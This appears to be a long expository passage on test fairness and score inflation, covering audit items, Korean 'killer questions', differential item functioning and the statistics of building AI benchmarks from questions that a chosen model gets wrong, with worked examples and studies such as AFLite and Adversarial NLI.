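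A difference in difficulty between the audit items and the ordinary ones is another possible reason for the main result, and it would work in the opposite direction. Even without coaching, the gap between a pupil's chances on an easier item and a harder one depends on the pupil's ability. On a standard model of test answers, a very strong pupil might have a 98% chance on the easier item and 95% on the harder one, a gap of 3 points. A middling pupil might have 82% and 62%, a gap of 20, and a weak pupil 27% and 12%, a gap of 15. The fourth-grade audit items were harder than the ordinary ones, so pupils near the middle of the range could have had the largest gaps even without coaching. The researchers adjusted for poverty and ethnicity, but not for each pupil's score the year before. When they widened the target group to include pupils up to two marks above the pass mark, the results hardly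 changed, which is as consistent with this explanation as with coaching. Comparing audit items with ordinary items that uncoached pupils find equally difficult would help to settle the question.

### South Korea's "killer questions"

An audit item should be manageable for a pupil who has learned the subject without being coached for the test. South Korean examiners, by contrast, wrote a few extremely hard "killer questions" for the College Scholastic Ability Test (Suneung), the national university entrance exam, because the most popular universities need to separate candidates who get almost everything right. Around half a million candidates sit the exam each November. In mathematics, the killer questions tended to appear in known positions, such as number 30, the last on the paper.

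Private cram schools sold practice in solving the "killer questions" that examiners had used to stretch the best-prepared candidates, which gave candidates another reason to pay for preparation. In June 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol told the education ministry to keep the exam within what schools teach. The ministry published examples of killer questions from recent papers and promised to remove such questions from that November's exam. It objected that they called for material or techniques that pupils would not meet in ordinary lessons. The examiners still had to separate the top candidates, and a question can be very hard without going beyond what those lessons cover.

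The exam in November 2023 was harder, even though the examiners said that it contained no killer questions. The Suneung reports standard scores, which show how far a candidate is above or below the average, so the top score is higher when a paper is hard and few candidates come close to full marks. In Korean language, the top score rose from 134 in 2022 to 150 in 2023, or from about 1.7 to 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The examiners had replaced a few extremely hard questions with more questions of moderate to high difficulty, including multiple-choice questions with more tempting wrong answers.

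The effect of such changes is easier to see in English because its grades depend on fixed marks. Any candidate who scores at least 90 out of 100 gets the top grade, however many others do the same. According to the Korea Institute for Curriculum and Evaluation, which sets the exam, 4.71% of candidates got the top grade in November 2023 and 6.22% in 2024. In November 2025 the figure fell to 3.11%, the lowest since English began using fixed marks in 2017. Candidates and teachers complained about dense passages, including one on Immanuel Kant's philosophy of law, and the head of the institute resigned that December.

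The paper was probably harder, so a mark of 90 no longer represented the same ability. The candidates were different each year, and the figures alone can't rule out a change in their English, but the proportion of excellent readers is very unlikely to have halved in twelve months. Removing killer questions had dealt with one source of unfair advantage, but it had not set a stable level of difficulty. That would have required linking the papers or trying out the questions in advance, which is a security risk in an exam with such high stakes.

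### The Golden Rule settlement and its critics

Insurance agents in Illinois had to pass a licensing exam written by the Educational Testing Service (ETS). In 1976, the Golden Rule Insurance Company and several applicants who had failed sued ETS and the state, arguing that the exam discriminated against black applicants. The parties settled in 1984 and agreed to a rule based on group results.

The settlement required ETS to sort its questions by how applicants had done on them. ETS had to favor questions that at least 40% of black applicants, white applicants and applicants overall had answered correctly, if the shares of black and white applicants who answered correctly differed by no more than 15 percentage points. Within each subject area, it had to use these questions first, as far as they were available, and give priority to those with smaller gaps.

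Supporters of the rule reasonably argued that if two questions test the same necessary knowledge equally well, the test should use the one with the smaller gap. Measurement experts objected that questions on the same topic often do not test it equally well. In *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987), Robert Linn and Fritz Drasgow argued that a difference in pass rates does not by itself show that a question is biased. The groups may differ in how much of the material they know, perhaps because of unequal schooling, and a good question will reflect that difference. A rule against large gaps would tend to remove the questions that best separate applicants who know the material from those who don't.

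Suppose an exam has two groups of 200 applicants, X and Y. In group X, 150 have high total scores and 50 have low ones, and in group Y the numbers are reversed. The table shows how many in each group get each of two questions right.

| Question and group | High scorers | Low scorers | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, group X | 120 of 150 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Question 1, group Y | 40 of 50 (80%) | 60 of 150 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
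| Question 2, group X | 105 of 150 (70%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| Question 2, group Y | 40 of 50 (80%) | 90 of 150 (60%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |

On question 1, applicants with similar scores do equally well in both groups. Group X still does 20 points better overall because it has more high scorers, so the gap would exceed the Golden Rule's 15-point limit. Question 2 has no overall gap, so the rule would favour it, but applicants in group X do 10 points worse on it than applicants in group Y with similar scores. Something about the question seems to put group X at a disadvantage that doesn't show in the overall pass rates.

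The rule would also favor a question that hardly measures the subject. If, in both groups, 62% of high scorers and 58% of low scorers got it right, the overall gap between the groups would be only 2 points. An exam of such questions would show little difference between the groups, but it would be poor at identifying competent insurance agents.

In 1987 Gregory Anrig, the president of ETS, said that agreeing to the settlement had been an error of judgment. ETS kept looking for unfair questions, though. Its researchers Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer adapted a method from medical statistics to compare test takers of similar ability.

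### Comparing test takers of equal ability

Question 2 shows differential item functioning (DIF), which means that an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. Testers usually take the total test score as the measure of ability. They divide test takers into score levels and make a table for each, with the groups as rows and right and wrong answers as columns. For high scorers on question 2, the table is:

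| Group | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| X | 105 | 45 |
| Y | 40 | 10 |

The odds of a right answer are 105 to 45, or 2.33, in group X and 4 in group Y. Dividing 2.33 by 4 gives an odds ratio of 0.58. An odds ratio of 1 would mean the item was equally hard for both groups at that level.

The Mantel–Haenszel method, which Holland and Thayer adapted, combines the tables into a single odds ratio:

Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N)

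At each level, A and B are the numbers of right and wrong answers in group X, C and D are the same for group Y, and N is the total. Question 2 gives (5.25 + 7.5)/(9 + 11.25), or 0.63. Question 1 gives exactly 1. Testers also check whether the result could be due to chance. If question 2 were equally hard for both groups, the usual test gives a probability of about 9% that a sample of only 400 applicants would produce a result at least this far from 1, so testers would want more data before dropping the question.

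Real exams use more score levels, and written answers can earn more than one mark. NYSED's *Algebra 1 Common Core Technical Report 2014* (2014) therefore uses a table with two rows and as many columns as needed for each score level. It classifies multiple-choice and written questions separately.

People still have to judge whether a flagged question is unfair. If group X does worse on a question about insurance law because its training course left out the topic, the question may be fair and the course at fault. If the question depends on an unfamiliar sporting metaphor, the testers should rewrite it. The method can also miss a disadvantage that affects every question equally. The total score usually comes from the same exam, so the disadvantage lowers the total as well, and no single question stands out.

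Koretz and Béguin propose looking for score inflation by using differential item functioning (DIF) analysis to compare pupils from different years. If this year's pupils do better on the old linking items than earlier pupils who did equally well on the audit items, coaching may have made the linking items easier. The method requires that pupils haven't been coached on the audit items, and that researchers have results on both kinds of item from before the coaching began.

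### Moscow's entrance problems

In the 1970s and 1980s, examiners at Moscow State University's mathematics faculty gave a different set of problems in the oral entrance exam to Jewish applicants and others whom the authorities did not want. They chose these problems with the explicit purpose of failing those applicants. Tanya Khovanova and Alexey Radul collected some of the problems in *Jewish Problems* (2011) and note that they had simple solutions that were very hard to find. If an applicant complained, examiners could show them a solution that took only a few lines of school mathematics.

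One problem asks for all real solutions to

2∛(2y − 1) = y³ + 1

An applicant who removes the cube root by cubing both sides gets an equation of the ninth degree. The short route is to call the cube root x. Then x³ + 1 = 2y, and the original equation becomes y³ + 1 = 2x. Subtracting one from the other gives

(x − y)(x² + xy + y² + 2) = 0

The second bracket is always positive, so x must equal y. That leaves y³ − 2y + 1 = 0, which has the solutions 1 and (−1 ± √5)/2. Each step uses school algebra, but few applicants would think of the first step in an oral exam.

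The problem is mathematically sound, has a correct answer, and might be a good question in a competition where everyone receives it. As an admission test, it showed almost nothing about the applicants who failed, since many of those admitted on ordinary problems would have failed it too. The New York researchers also looked for unfamiliar questions, but they drew them from material that pupils were supposed to know, gave them to random or representative samples, and compared the results with those on ordinary questions. In Moscow, two applicants with the same ability could get different results because the examiners had already decided which of them should pass. This became visible only when people compared which applicants had received which problems, rather than checking the problems one at a time.

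## The mathematics of choosing questions that a model gets wrong

Unlike the Moscow examiners, who had decided in advance who should fail, testers who refresh an AI benchmark usually just want harder questions. A quick way to find some is to run a current model and keep the items it gets wrong. In the simplest version, they draw a fair sample of 1,000 arithmetic items, give each item once to a single adversary model, and publish the ones it fails as the new test. The model's score then falls for several reasons that have little to do with its arithmetic ability.

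### Failures that were bad luck

AI models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Suppose the adversary model has a 60% chance of getting each of 1,000 items right. It gets about 600 right and 400 wrong, and the testers keep the 400. On the recorded answers to those items, it scores 0%. If it tries the same 400 again, it will get about 240 right, or 60%, because it missed them only by chance.

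Real items differ in difficulty. If p is the model's chance on a given item and E means the average over the pool, its expected score on a retest of its failures is

E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

If a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 500 items correctly and a 30% chance on each of another 500, it averages 60% and fails about 50 of the easier items and 350 of the harder ones. On a retest of those 400 failed items, it would get about 45 of the easier ones and 105 of the harder ones right, for a score of 37.5%. A model that fails exactly the same items every time would score zero on the retest.

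Testers can remove this error by discarding the answers they used for selection and scoring only fresh ones. They can also keep only the items that the model fails several times. In the mixed pool, requiring four failures in a row would remove practically all the slips and leave about 120 of the harder items, which the model would get right 30% of the time on a retest. If every item had p = 60%, the same rule would leave about 26 items, and the model would still get 60% of them right on a retest, because the pool contained no harder items.

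The loose selection rule for *Humanity's First Exam* lets in many questions that a model missed only by a slip, which helps explain why the leading models still did so well on the finished set.

### Equally good models with different mistakes

Now suppose that models always give the same answer to the same item, so luck plays no part. Models A and B each fail 200 of the 1,000 items, including 100 that both fail. If the testers keep only the items A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. Keeping only the items B failed reverses the scores.

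Two more models show how misleading the result can be. Model C also gets 800 right but fails 150 of the items that A fails. Model D gets only 700 right, but its mistakes are unrelated to A's, so it fails 30% of the items that A fails.

| Model | Right answers in the full pool | Failures shared with A | Score on A's 200 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 | 0% |
| C | 800 | 150 | 25% |
| B | 800 | 100 | 50% |
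| D | 700 | 60 | 70% |

When a test contains only questions that model A, the adversary, gets wrong, another model's score depends only on how many of A's failures it shares. This lowers the scores of models that resemble A, especially its close relatives, and the weakest model can come top. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that the order of models changed with the choice of adversary, and that a filtered set can be unfairly hard for models built on the same base as the adversary.

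Using several adversary models solves only part of the problem. If the testers keep every item that A or B fails, they have 300 items, and A and B both score 33%. That restores the tie between them, but a model D whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs still scores 70%. An item that several unrelated models fail is more likely to be hard for models in general, so a varied panel makes comparisons between models outside it fairer. The panel's own members are still at a disadvantage, so the testers would do better to pick models that nobody wants to rank.

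### Wrong answers in the key

An answer-key error is an item whose official answer is wrong or disputable. Suppose a share e of the pool has such errors. The model gets a share a of the sound items right, and on an item with a wrong key it has a chance g of giving the same wrong answer as the key. The filter then keeps e(1 − g) of the pool as items with wrong keys and (1 − e)(1 − a) as sound items, so the share of errors in the new test is

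e(1 − g) / [e(1 − g) + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

With e and g both at 5%, the pool of 1,000 has 50 wrong keys and 950 sound items.

| Model's accuracy on sound items | Wrong keys kept | Sound items kept | Share of wrong keys in the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5 | 475 | 9% |
| 90% | 47.5 | 95 | 33% |
| 98% | 47.5 | 19 | 71% |

As models improve, the number of questions with wrong answer keys stays the same, while the questions with correct keys disappear from the test. A model that answered every question correctly would score only 29% on the last of these tests, because the key would mark it wrong on the other 71%. Anyone reading that score would think the test was extremely hard.

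Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, writes the same relation as θ = πc/f, where π is the share of wrong labels in the original set, c is the share of those that survive the filter, f is the share of all items that survive, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors. In the middle row of the table, 5% × 95% / 14.25% gives 33%. Guo tested this on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and found wrong labels on 11.1% of all images but on 61% of those that 66 image classifiers all got wrong. Chance had little effect on which images survived. When the same classifiers saw eight new crops of each surviving image, they gave the official label only 0.7% of the time.

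The remedies for bad luck and for unequal treatment make this problem worse. If testers keep only the items that three unrelated models, each 90% accurate, all fail, about 43 items with wrong keys and only one sound item remain, so 98% of the new test has wrong keys. In practice, models share many of their failures because some sound items are hard for all of them. More sound items therefore remain than in this calculation, which is partly why Guo's figure is only 61% even with 66 classifiers.

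Checking the answers after filtering is the obvious solution, but the checks have to be thorough. In the 98% case, if reviewers find and delete four-fifths of the wrong keys, 9.5 remain alongside the 19 sound items, so a third of the test is still wrong. ImageNet-A is a more encouraging example. A classifier filtered its photographs, and people then picked out the clear ones. Guo reports on a sample that one annotator labelled without seeing any model's answers. Among the images the annotator could decide, 10% had wrong labels, about the same as in ImageNet itself. But the annotator marked nearly a third of the sample as unclear, so the true rate could be much higher.

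Guo also found that the images were still hard after the bad labels were removed. Of 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, 444 showed only the labelled object, according to two sets of human labels. Other models scored 22% on the whole set and 44% on the confirmed images.

In some domains, testers can check that a task is solvable without using a human reviewer. *EvoBench* (2026), a framework for testing environmental models, looks for river basins where even the best learned model predicts badly. It requires several independent models to fail, then compares them with conventional hydrological models. If a conventional model predicts the basin acceptably, the task must be possible with the available data. A separate check uses a conservation law to find faulty measurements. Testers could similarly recompute an arithmetic answer key with a calculator, but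 many benchmark questions have no equivalent check.

### Items that need a second ability

Even with perfect keys and fresh answers, filtering can change what a test measures. Item response models make this easier to see. They treat the chance of a right answer as a function of the test taker's ability and the properties of the item. The common two-parameter version is

P(right) = σ(α(θ − δ))

where θ is the taker's ability, δ is the item's difficulty and α is its discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. A taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance, and with α = 1 a taker two units better has an 88% chance.

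Many items need more than one ability. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes an extension in which each item has a separate weight, or loading, for each ability. With two abilities, in the notation of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), it becomes

P(right) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

where a₁ and a₂ are the loadings and a higher d makes the item easier.

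Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 arithmetic items are plain sums, which depend only on arithmetic (a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0). The other 100 show their numbers in a cluttered chart, so they also depend on chart reading (a₁ = 1, a₂ = 1). Every item has d = 0. Model A has an arithmetic ability of 3 and a chart-reading ability of −3, while model B's abilities are 2 and 0.

| Model | Plain sums | Chart items | All 1,000 items | A's failures, answered afresh |
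|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 91% | 71% |
| B | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

Model A fails about 43 plain sums and 50 chart items, so chart items rise from 10% of the old test to 54% of the new one, and A goes from narrowly leading B to trailing well behind. Both models answer the new test afresh, so luck doesn't explain the drop. If testers keep only the items that A fails twice, about 2 plain sums and 25 chart items remain, and the arithmetic test has become a chart-reading test. Repeated sampling protects against slips, but it speeds up this change.

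In Koretz and Béguin's terms, the filter has changed the test weights. Chart reading may well belong in the test, but the specification gave it only a tenth of the items. Testers can keep the original proportions by filtering plain sums and chart items separately and filling nine-tenths of the test with plain sums, and they then get back scores of 91% and 88%. This works only for abilities they have thought to list, and a filter may also favor items that require others, such as coping with an unusual font or following a double negative.

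The effect of the shift also depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated across models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) fitted a two-ability model to MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Ability in science and mathematics had a correlation of 0.965 with ability in the other subjects. If that holds for the models being compared, changing the mix of subjects would rarely change their ranking much. But a quirk that affects one family of models can lower that family's score without showing up in a correlation across many models.

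Fitting an item response model to the filtered answers does not fix the problem on its own. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* points out that when an item rewards two abilities, an analysis that allows only one ability per benchmark blends them. Its example is an item about harmful behaviour that also rewards truthfulness.

### Items that every model fails

Adversarial filtering, taken to its limit, leaves only items that all current models fail, and these items cannot rank those models. If two models get 80 and 70 right on a test of 100 items, and the testers add 900 items that both models fail, the scores drop to 8% and 7%. The test looks much harder, but the models are still ten items apart and in the same order.

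In the two-parameter model of item response theory, the Fisher information of an item measures how much one answer helps in estimating the taker's ability. It equals α²P(1 − P), where P is the taker's chance of answering correctly and α is how sharply the item separates stronger takers from weaker ones. With α = 1, an item that the taker has a 50% chance of getting right gives 0.25, and one with a 2% chance gives about 0.02. About 13 of the harder items therefore give as much information as one of the easier ones. Adaptive tests choose each question to maximise this quantity, as *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) explains.

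Many ordinary benchmarks contain many uninformative items. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) found that the image classifiers it studied all got the same 46.0% of ImageNet's test images right and the same 11.5% wrong, leaving only 42.5% on which any two of them could differ. Items that every model fails can still be useful later, when a better model solves some of them, or as evidence that no current model can do something, provided the items are sound. In *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, all 12 models failed 695 of the 23,250 candidate items, and people who checked those failures found that 27.8% were defective.

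Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, build a theory of how benchmarks wear out on the same idea. They define a benchmark's validity B, more narrowly than this term's usual meaning, as a sum over its items:

B = Σ ωⱼ φ(δⱼ − c)(1 − zⱼ)

Here ωⱼ is the weight of item j, δⱼ is its difficulty and c is the capability of the best models. The number zⱼ, from 0 to 1, measures how predictable the item is to developers or models, for instance because it appears in training data. The function φ is largest when an item's difficulty matches the best models' capability, and decreases as the gap between them grows. In this model, a published score is the system's true quality plus a systematic bias plus random noise divided by B, so halving B doubles the noise.

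Esposito and Zhang do not specify the exact shape of φ. Suppose it is the bell curve e^(−x²/2), and a test has three equally weighted, unexposed items of difficulty 1, 2 and 3. When the best models are at 2, B is about 2.2. When they reach 4, B falls to about 0.75, and the noise nearly triples. Replacing the items with ones at 3, 4 and 5 restores B to 2.2, but items at 5, 6 and 7 leave it at 0.75, because they are as far above the models' level as the original items are below it.

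This is a good argument for refreshing a saturated test, and for stopping before every model fails. But B affects only the noise. In the examples above, the penalty for resembling the adversary model and the shift towards chart reading are systematic biases that remain however large B is. The theory also gives all leading models one shared capability c, so it cannot represent two models for which different items are hard.

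Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because few experts can write the hardest ones. If so, choosing items that a model gets wrong will become more tempting as models improve. They also show that firms have an incentive to influence which items a benchmark includes or retires. A developer could easily do this by suggesting a rival's model as the adversary.

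### Repeating the process over many rounds

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies what happens when testers keep collecting questions that models get wrong and developers train new models on them. It shows how repeated selection affects a set of questions, but it judges success by how accurate the models become, so its results do not establish whether a filtered test ranks models fairly.

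The simpler of the two set-ups is called the path. Developers first train a model until its error rate on the current data is at most ε. Annotators then find the cases in the population of interest that this model gets wrong. The organisers mix these failures in equal parts with the starting data and the failures of any earlier models, and the developers train the next model on the mixture. At the end, all the models vote on each case.

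Suppose ε = 1%, the starting data match the population, and some model could do the yes-or-no task perfectly. Model 1 is wrong on at most 1% of cases. Its failures make up half the training data for model 2, so model 2 can get at most 2% of them wrong without exceeding its 1% error limit. Models 1 and 2 are therefore both wrong on at most 0.02% of all cases. The same reasoning gives 0.03% for models 1 and 3, and 0.06% for models 2 and 3. A majority vote of the three models is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of these figures, 0.11% or 11ε², which is far below 1%.

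Further rounds may achieve little. Shirali and colleagues construct a case in which every model misses the same small core of examples, however long the process continues. The core makes up ε²/8 of the population, or one case in 80,000 when ε is 1%. Because it is such a small part of each model's failures, the next model can miss it too without exceeding its error limit. Other sequences of models might do better, and one in 80,000 is far below 0.11%, so further rounds could still reduce the error. The proof shows only that more rounds are not guaranteed to bring the error below the scale of ε².

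Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process with small models on a set of images and a set of sentence pairs. They used only examples that a base model had already classified correctly, so perfect accuracy was possible in principle. The vote's error rate still levelled off above zero, and runs that resembled the theoretical bad case early tended to end with higher error rates.

Their second set-up is hierarchical. The organisers treat the vote of three models as a single model, collect the cases that the vote gets wrong, and use them to start another three-round path. After three such paths, they take a vote of the three votes. The error is then at most 543ε³, or about 0.05% when ε is 1%. This is roughly half the limit for a single path, but it takes nine models instead of three. When ε is 5%, the hierarchical limit is 6.8%, compared with 2.75% for a single path, so the hierarchy improves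 the guarantee only when the models are already quite accurate.

Wrong labels spoil the process much sooner. Suppose that 10% of cases have random labels, and that model 1 does as well as possible on those and also fails sound cases that make up 1% of the population. It fails half the randomly labelled cases, or 5% of the population, so five-sixths of its failures have random labels. After the organisers mix these failures half and half with the starting data, 47% of the new benchmark is randomly labelled. The answer-key formula gives the same five-sixths, with e = 10% and g = 50%. If the model makes fewer mistakes on sound cases, the randomly labelled share of the new benchmark can exceed half after one round.

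The theory also assumes that annotators find a model's mistakes in their true proportions, which is unlikely if they keep returning to one weakness.

### When removing questions improves the test

All these calculations assume that the pool measures the right thing. If a shortcut solves some of the items, removing them can make the test more accurate. Suppose the 1,000 arithmetic items are multiple-choice, and in 500 of them the right answer is always the longest option. A model that can calculate 60% of the sums correctly has also learned to use this pattern. It gets all of those 500 right and 300 of the others, for a score of 80%. The testers write a simple program that always picks the longest option, and delete the items it reliably solves. If those sums were no easier than the rest, the model's score falls to 60%, which matches its ability to calculate. If the testers had instead deleted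 the items that the model got right, its score would have been zero.

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied this argument to shortcuts that people may not have noticed. Their method, AFLite, uses a language model to turn each item into a list of numerical features. It then repeatedly splits the items at random, trains simple classifiers on one part and uses them to predict the answers in the other. It removes the items whose answers are most predictable and repeats the process on the rest.

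Their main example was SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for which a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the second sentences had left clues in them, so a model that saw only the second sentence got 72% right, compared with about a third for guessing. After filtering, that model scored 48.5%. The score of the best model that saw both sentences fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. Training on less data explains little of this drop, because the same model trained on a random sample of equal size still scored 88.3% on the original test.

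Better evidence that the removed items contained shortcuts comes from HANS, a separate test for detecting models that rely on superficial similarities between sentences. Le Bras and colleagues trained a model on a more lightly filtered version of SNLI and tested it on three kinds of HANS item. It scored 94%, 46% and 39%, compared with 88%, 28% and 22% for a model trained on all the original data, even though it had only a third as many training examples. The two models did about equally well on other independent tests.

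The filter probably removed some good questions too. Human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%, even though people who read both sentences didn't need the clues. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may delete items that are genuinely easy. Disputed labels may also have become more common, as the answer-key formula predicts. So not all of the 30-point fall in the best model's score should count as a correction for shortcuts.

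A filter can also miss shortcuts that only a stronger model can use. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges and showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders. He removed the questions that Haiku answered correctly in at least five of them, leaving 8,128. Haiku then scored 20.4% on these from the options alone, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the filter had disproportionately kept questions on which Haiku's preferred option was wrong. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still scored 51.5% from the options alone.

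Eleven of the twelve other models tested could answer 52% to 79% of the removed questions from the options alone. But among eleven models that were reading the options, those whose choices agreed more often with Haiku's tended to lose more from the filtering, with a correlation of about 0.58.

GPT-5.6's success may partly reflect legal knowledge, since the correct option is often the only one that states the law accurately. Examiners might reasonably want to reward that knowledge, but the score would still be poor evidence that the model can apply the law to a question. Changing the format deals with the problem more directly. In LEXam, another set of law questions, the options refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii". Ovcharov found that models did no better than chance when they saw only these options, because the options contain no law to recognise.

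## Experiments that filtered or wrote questions against a chosen model

Ovcharov filtered his law questions against a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5. To measure how much a filtered test depends on the model chosen, researchers have to filter the same pool of questions with different models and compare the results. Phang, Chen and colleagues did this with 18 models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). Around the same time, other groups paid people to write questions that a particular model would get wrong. The largest of Phang's models had about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and today's leading models are far more capable than any system in these early experiments. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but testers still pick questions in much the same ways.

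### Filtering the same tests with 18 adversaries

Phang and colleagues used four existing tests. In SNLI and the similar MNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, choosing from three possible answers. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

They filtered the tests with AFLite, the method that Le Bras and colleagues used against shortcuts, and adapted it so that test items never influenced the classifiers that judged them. For MNLI, it worked like this:

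1. Train the adversary model on a tenth of the task's training examples, then use it to turn every training example and test item into a list of numbers.
2. Draw 50,000 training examples at random and train a simple classifier to predict the right label from the numbers. Do this 64 times with different draws.
3. Let all 64 classifiers predict the label of each test item, and delete every item that at least 48 of them get right.
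4. Delete up to 10,000 of the most predictable training examples by the same standard, so that the next classifiers can't rely on the most obvious patterns.
5. Repeat with what is left, until fewer than 10,000 training examples are that predictable.

The first round alone usually deleted more than half of the test. The researchers then trained fresh copies of all 18 models on the full training data and ran each copy on every filtered test. The fresh copies' answers had not been used in the filtering, so one-off mistakes don't explain the results.

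On the full MNLI test, all but the two weakest models scored between 81% and 91%. After the test was filtered with the strongest adversary, a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%. SNLI scores also fell nearly to the level of guessing. On the two common-sense tests, most models still scored well above that level, perhaps because those tests were less saturated and had fewer easy items to delete.

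Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly all models, so the items left after filtering were hard in general, not just for the adversary. But the very weakest models did slightly better on three of the four tests as the adversary got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on crude rules of thumb. In their explanation, a strong adversary solves the items that break those rules, so the filter deletes them, while a weak adversary leaves them in.

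### Why the rankings moved

The order of the models changed with the adversary, especially on MNLI and SNLI. Phang and colleagues offer a worrying explanation and a milder one, which is that a stronger adversary leaves more items so hard that every model is close to guessing, so luck decides the order. After filtering with the strongest adversaries, the MNLI scores all lay between about 35% and 45%. Eighteen models spread evenly over that range would be only about 0.6 points apart. If 1,000 items remained and the models' mistakes were unrelated, the difference between the scores of two models with the same true accuracy of 40% would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Many models with neighbouring ranks would therefore swap places even if the filter were fair. The four best models were also within 0.6 points of each other on the full MNLI test, so their order was uncertain even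 before filtering.

When the adversary and the test taker came from the same base model, almost every model fell in the ranking, often by several places, and none rose. Luck doesn't explain this, because it would have moved models in the middle of the ranking up about as often as down. The two copies were trained separately for the task and shared only their earlier training on general text, so weaknesses from that stage must have carried over. Developers often build several products on one base model, and a filter that uses one of them could put the others at a disadvantage too.

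The filter also picked out items on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each MNLI item, and the test makers had accepted it if at least three agreed, so the minimum agreement was 60%. Average agreement was 88.5% on the full test, about 91% on the items deleted in the first round, and 73.2% on the items that survived the strongest adversary. This would be expected if filtering concentrates answer-key errors, but agreement is also lower on ambiguous items and on items so difficult that careless people get them wrong.

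Phang and colleagues point out that disputed items can still be useful if testers collect more labels and ask models to predict how people's answers divide. A plain percentage score counts only one label as correct. They also suggest filtering with several different adversaries at once, which might reduce the penalty to each one. This wouldn't solve the problem of disputed labels, because it appeared whichever adversary they used.

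### Writing sentences to fool BERT and RoBERTa

In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues had people write new items for the same task as MNLI. A paid online worker saw a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a sentence that fitted the label but the model might misjudge. The worker saw the model's answer immediately and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If the model was wrong, other people checked the label. The test sets contain only items that the model got wrong and that passed this check.

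The first of three rounds used BERT, a language model from Google, as the adversary. The second used the stronger RoBERTa, which had also trained on items from the first round. In the third, RoBERTa had trained on items from both earlier rounds, and the passages came from a wider range of sources, including news and fiction. In the last two rounds, the software switched at random between several copies of RoBERTa so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of one copy.

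BERT scored exactly zero on the first round's test, as the method guarantees. The RoBERTa adversaries scored 19% and 20% on their own rounds, well below the 33% expected from guessing. Nie and colleagues also trained BERT, RoBERTa and a third model, XLNet, on the same data, which included all three rounds:

| Model | SNLI (ordinary test) | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) |
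|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.4% | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| XLNet | 91.8% | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |

RoBERTa beat BERT by 16 points on the round written against BERT, but by less than one point on the rounds written against RoBERTa. XLNet, which no round was written against, scored higher than RoBERTa on both of those later rounds. Each test had only 1,000 to 1,200 items, so XLNet's small lead in the second round could be due to chance. RoBERTa's lead over BERT shrank too much for chance to explain, but the later rounds were also harder in general, which may have narrowed the gaps between scores.

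The model disagreed with the worker's label on 29.7% of the examples in the first round and 16.6% in the second. Checkers confirmed the worker's label in only some of these cases, which made up 18.3% and 8.1% of all examples. So more than a third of the model's apparent mistakes in the first round, and about half in the second, were not confirmed. The unconfirmed share rose, as the answer-key formula predicts for a better model. The checks seem to have removed most of the doubtful items, since a linguist who later reviewed 500 items from each round found that only 3% to 4% were ambiguous or had debatable labels. AFLite has no such step, which may be one reason its filtered tests contained so many disputed items.

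The writers also changed what the test covered. In the linguist's sample, 38% of items from the first round involved numbers or quantities, but by the third round that share had fallen by more than half. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) suggests that writers start by trying many kinds of reasoning and then converge on whatever is hardest for the current adversary. Once the next adversary has trained on those items, the writers have a reason to try other kinds.

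### Three sets of reading questions

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used a similar method for reading comprehension. Workers wrote questions about a passage and marked the words that answered them. The researchers made three sets of questions, one each against BERT, RoBERTa and an older, weaker model called BiDAF. The sets are known together as AdversarialQA. All three models had been trained on SQuAD, a large collection of ordinary reading comprehension questions.

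Each adversary got none of the questions in its own set exactly right. Bartolo and colleagues then retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The new copies answered 12% (BiDAF), 19% (BERT) and 16% (RoBERTa) of the questions exactly right. Each adversary had therefore failed some questions that a new copy with the same design and training data could answer.

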